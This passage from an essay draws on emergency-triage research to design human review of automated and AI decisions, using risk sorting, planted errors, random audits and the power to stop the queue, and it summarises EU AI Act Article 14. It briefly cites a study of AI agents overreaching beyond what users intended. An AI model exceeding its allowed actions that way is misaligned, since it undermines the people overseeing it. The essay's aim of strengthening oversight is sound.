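A senior doctor at the front desk might notice dangers that a nurse misses, but the trials provide more evidence about how quickly such teams work. In Ontario, researchers randomly assigned a doctor and a nurse to assist at triage on 65 of 131 weekday shifts. *Implementing wait-time reductions under Ontario government benchmarks (Pay-for-Results)* reports that the median stay of discharged high-acuity patients was 4 hours 5 minutes on those shifts, compared with 4 hours 29 minutes on the others. For low-acuity patients, the median stay was 13 minutes shorter on shifts with the extra staff.

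Other results vary. *A systematic review of triage-related interventions to improve patient flow* found six studies of triage teams that included a doctor, three of medium and three of low quality. The total stay fell by 11% in a Canadian study, but in Northern Ireland patients saw a doctor sooner without leaving any sooner.

Handing the patient over may use up the time saved by having a doctor at triage. *Medical Team Evaluation* describes a study by Traub in which patients' stays fell by 45% when the triage doctor handled the whole case, but rose by 8% when that doctor passed the patient to a second doctor. The second doctor ordered more tests for over half of those patients.

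In one comparison of judgement that Washington cites, computer-assisted triage identified the largest share of the patients who later needed admission, while doctors were better at recognising those who did not. Doctors may have had a higher threshold for predicting admission, so this isn't evidence that they were better at telling the two groups apart.

### Training and audit

Training looks effective in written tests. Pontisidis, Bellali and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of triage training on nurses with Emergency severity index*, gave Greek nurses a five-hour online course. The 117 who completed all the tests triaged an average of 3.1 of 8 written ESI cases correctly before the course, 6.2 straight afterwards and 5.6 three months later. The study had no control group, and the nurses had volunteered. By the last test, 74.4% were overtriaging with the ESI, compared with 55.6% before the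 course, so part of the lasting gain may have come from greater caution.

The Basel study tested whether training improved the triage of real patients. Grossmann and colleagues gave nurses a one-hour lecture built around actual cases of undertriage in older people. Two experts read the triage notes without knowing which level the nurse had chosen. They judged 22.5% of patients undertriaged before the lecture and about 24% a year after it. These results are compatible with a fall of up to about four percentage points (calculated from the published counts), but not with the halving the researchers had hoped for.

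Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the problem. On a test of six cases and a definition, ten nurses scored 4.9 out of 6 before the lecture and 5.3 after it. Grossmann and colleagues speculate that some nurses knowingly departed from the scale because a level 2 patient needed a place at once and the department was full, which a lecture would not change.

An audit in Egypt had a much better result. In *Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale*, Mohamed, Abdulaziz and colleagues (2026) reviewed two weeks of triage at a hospital in Dokki, spent three weeks giving lectures, bedside coaching and pocket cards, then reviewed another two weeks. The share of correct triage levels rose from 73.8% to 90.6%.

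There are several reasons to expect a smaller improvement elsewhere. The staff knew about the second review, which began the day after the coaching ended. The reviewers were not blinded, and they did not separate undertriage from overtriage. The paper also gives the same number of eligible patients, 434, for each fortnight, and some undescribed selection of cases seems more likely than coincidence.

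A primary care audit, *Evaluation and Enhancement of Triaging Services Through Quality Improvement Tools*, also reports more accurate triage at its second review. Sax and colleagues cite other studies that support refresher courses, monitoring and feedback, but still call for trials. The Greek nurses' decline within three months is also a reason to prefer repeated audits, like those in Bonn, to a single course.

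### Checklists and second opinions

A general reminder to think again has little effect. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, whose letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what is missing, consider the opposite and imagine the worst case. In a randomised trial, doctors who used it solved an average of 2.8 of ten misleading cases, while those who didn't solved 3.1. The checklist didn't noticeably slow them down either. Only 76 of the 300 people who started gave usable answers, fewer than half of the 168 the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

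In separate interviews, doctors said they liked the tool and felt it made them more careful. Managers who judge a safeguard by what staff say about it could easily be misled.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. Without the three studies that first trained people with the tool, diagnostic accuracy improved by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which would move a doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results for training against bias, including one study of medical students in which it did not reduce errors.

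Specific checklists, such as one for reading an ECG, may work better than the general advice to "consider the opposite" because they show the doctor where to look. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to verify an ECG reading or a diagnosis of heart valve disease that they had already made.

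Another person can also do the checking. In a trial at six French emergency departments, doctors briefly presented their cases to each other three times a day and received feedback. *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) reports that 6.4% of 840 patients had an adverse event during the cross-checking periods, compared with 10.7% of 840 during usual care. The people who identified the events did not know which period a patient came from. Near misses accounted for most of the difference. Preventable serious events fell by 29%, but the confidence interval runs from a 57% fall to an 18% rise.

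This is the strongest evidence here that an added check can reduce errors, though it concerns doctors' care in general, not triage levels. The doctor had to explain the case aloud to a colleague, which is quite different from sending it to someone else to sign.

### Seven safeguards for reviewers

People who review automated decisions could use similar safeguards. The table shows which ones researchers have tried in review work or with doctors who receive advice from software, and which ones we can only infer from triage.

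| Safeguard | Basis | Evidence for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Sort cases by risk | tested in review, in one form | users who set their own rules for an agent blocked less overreach than users who judged every action |
| Judge before seeing the recommendation | tested with doctors using diagnostic software | software helped whether they consulted it first or second |
| Show the raw facts | inferred from triage | nurses can question the patient, and doctors tested less for clots when the note named another diagnosis |
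| Insert known errors | tested in review as a measurement | Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |
| Audit a random sample | tested in review as a measurement | experts judged only 29.4% of a sample of overridden kidney-drug alerts appropriate to override |
| Limit caseload | inferred from triage | hurried nurses report cutting assessments short |
| Give authority to stop the queue | inferred from triage | Washington's triage nurse could not get a sick child admitted to the treatment area |

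Sorting by risk is triage applied to decisions, and it can fail for the same reasons. Suppose a hospital checks only the triage levels that its software assigns with low confidence. The software has no record of the woman's two days of tiredness, so it may assign level 3 with high confidence, and nobody will look at her case. Rules based on potential harm, such as checking every command that deletes data, don't depend on the software's confidence. But sorting only brings a case to the attention of a person, who may still approve a mistake. In Yan's study of agents, most of the overreach went ahead because users explicitly approved it.

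A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the recommendation has to do the whole assessment, so this safeguard is too slow to use on every case. It may still be worth using on a small share of cases, because comparing her first and final answers shows how often she abandons a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation, even if her final decisions are no better.

Showing the raw facts means showing what the machine received, not what it cites to support its answer. This matters because doctors in an earlier experiment gave up correct answers more often when a language model's wrong answer came with a source. A reviewer should be able to see, for instance, that nobody entered an ECG.

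Managers can plant errors to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, but research on rare targets in visual search doesn't establish that this happens in review work. Someone has to remove every planted error before it takes effect. The errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot only the planted ones.

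Some evidence from review suggests that a heavy caseload makes reviewers less accurate. Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands after many prompts, but a long shift had no clear effect on nurses at the Swedish helpline. A minimum time per case would be a poor substitute for a limit on caseload, because a reviewer can stare at a screen without thinking about the case.

Reviewers most need the authority to stop the queue when a machine repeats a mistake. A reviewer who sees the same wrong denial five times in a morning can correct those five claims, but the next 50 patients could get the same denial unless someone suspends the rule. Most automated decisions can wait more safely than emergency patients can, so the case for giving reviewers this authority is stronger than the triage evidence alone suggests.

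### Two thousand decisions a day

This example uses assumed rates to show how these choices affect staffing. A machine makes 2,000 decisions a day, and 40 of them are wrong. Under one plan, reviewers spend 20 seconds on every decision and detect 30% of the errors. Under the other, they spend six minutes on each of the 200 riskiest decisions and detect 80% of the errors among those.

| Plan | Staff hours a day | Errors among the cases checked | Errors caught |
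|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on all 2,000 | 11 | 40 | 12 |
| 6 minutes on the riskiest 200, which contain half the errors | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 minutes on 200, with sorting no better than chance | 20 | 4 | 3 |

The careful plan catches more than the quick one only if the riskiest 200 contain more than 15 of the 40 errors. It also takes almost twice as long. If reviewers spent the same 20 hours on all 2,000 decisions, they would have 36 seconds for each and could match the careful plan by detecting 40% of the errors instead of 30%. The manager could insert errors to measure whether the extra 16 seconds per decision would achieve that.

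Under the quick plan, hurried reviewers also change decisions that were right, and the table leaves out these errors. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see, they add about 20 errors a day under the quick plan and about 2 under the careful one.

Suppose the manager chooses the careful plan and reviewers catch only 3 errors a day. They would catch about that many if the sorting were useless and 36 errors a day were passing through the other 1,800 decisions. They would also catch about 3 if the machine had improved and made only 8 errors a day, half of them among the riskiest 200.

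Reviewers can tell the two apart by checking a random sample. Spending six minutes on each of 50 decisions a day from the remaining 1,800 would add 5 hours of daily work and give 1,500 checks in a 30-day month.

| True situation | Caught each day among the riskiest 200 | Found in a month of random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 errors a day, half in the riskiest 200 | 16 | 13 |
| 40 errors a day, sorting no better than chance | 3 | 24 |
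| 8 errors a day, half in the riskiest 200 | 3 | 3 |

The random checks catch very few of the errors that get past the sorting (13 of about 600 in a month in the first row), but they help estimate how many remain. If the checks detect 80% of errors, finding 13 in 1,500 checks implies about 20 missed errors a day, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 33. After one month, the manager therefore has only a rough idea of the scale of the problem.

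The estimate also depends on the 80% detection rate, which again has to be measured with inserted errors. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 inserted errors, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between 71% and 87%.

If the machine's output doubles but the number of staff stays the same, reviewers on the quick plan have only 10 seconds for each decision. Reviewers on the careful plan still have six minutes, but they check the riskiest 5% of decisions instead of the riskiest 10%. More errors will pass unchecked, and the random checks will show how many.

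### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text of *Article 14* reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, according to *Article 14 human oversight*. A provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

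*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the article lists five things the person in charge of oversight must be able to do. Together with aai-institute's *Human Oversight* and Safeguards AI's *Article 14 Human Oversight* (2025), it gives the substance of the list:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- avoid relying on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
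- disregard or override its output
- intervene or stop it

A separate provision, Article 26(2), requires deployers to give these people competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. Safeguards AI's December 2025 guide gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it through the Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

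The power to stop the system is similar to the authority to stop the queue. The duty to guard against over-reliance is harder to meet, since even the trained doctors in Pakistan did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The list sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could train its reviewers, give them an override button and still allow them only 20 seconds a case. Whether regulators would accept that as effective oversight may depend on whether anyone has measured what those reviewers miss.
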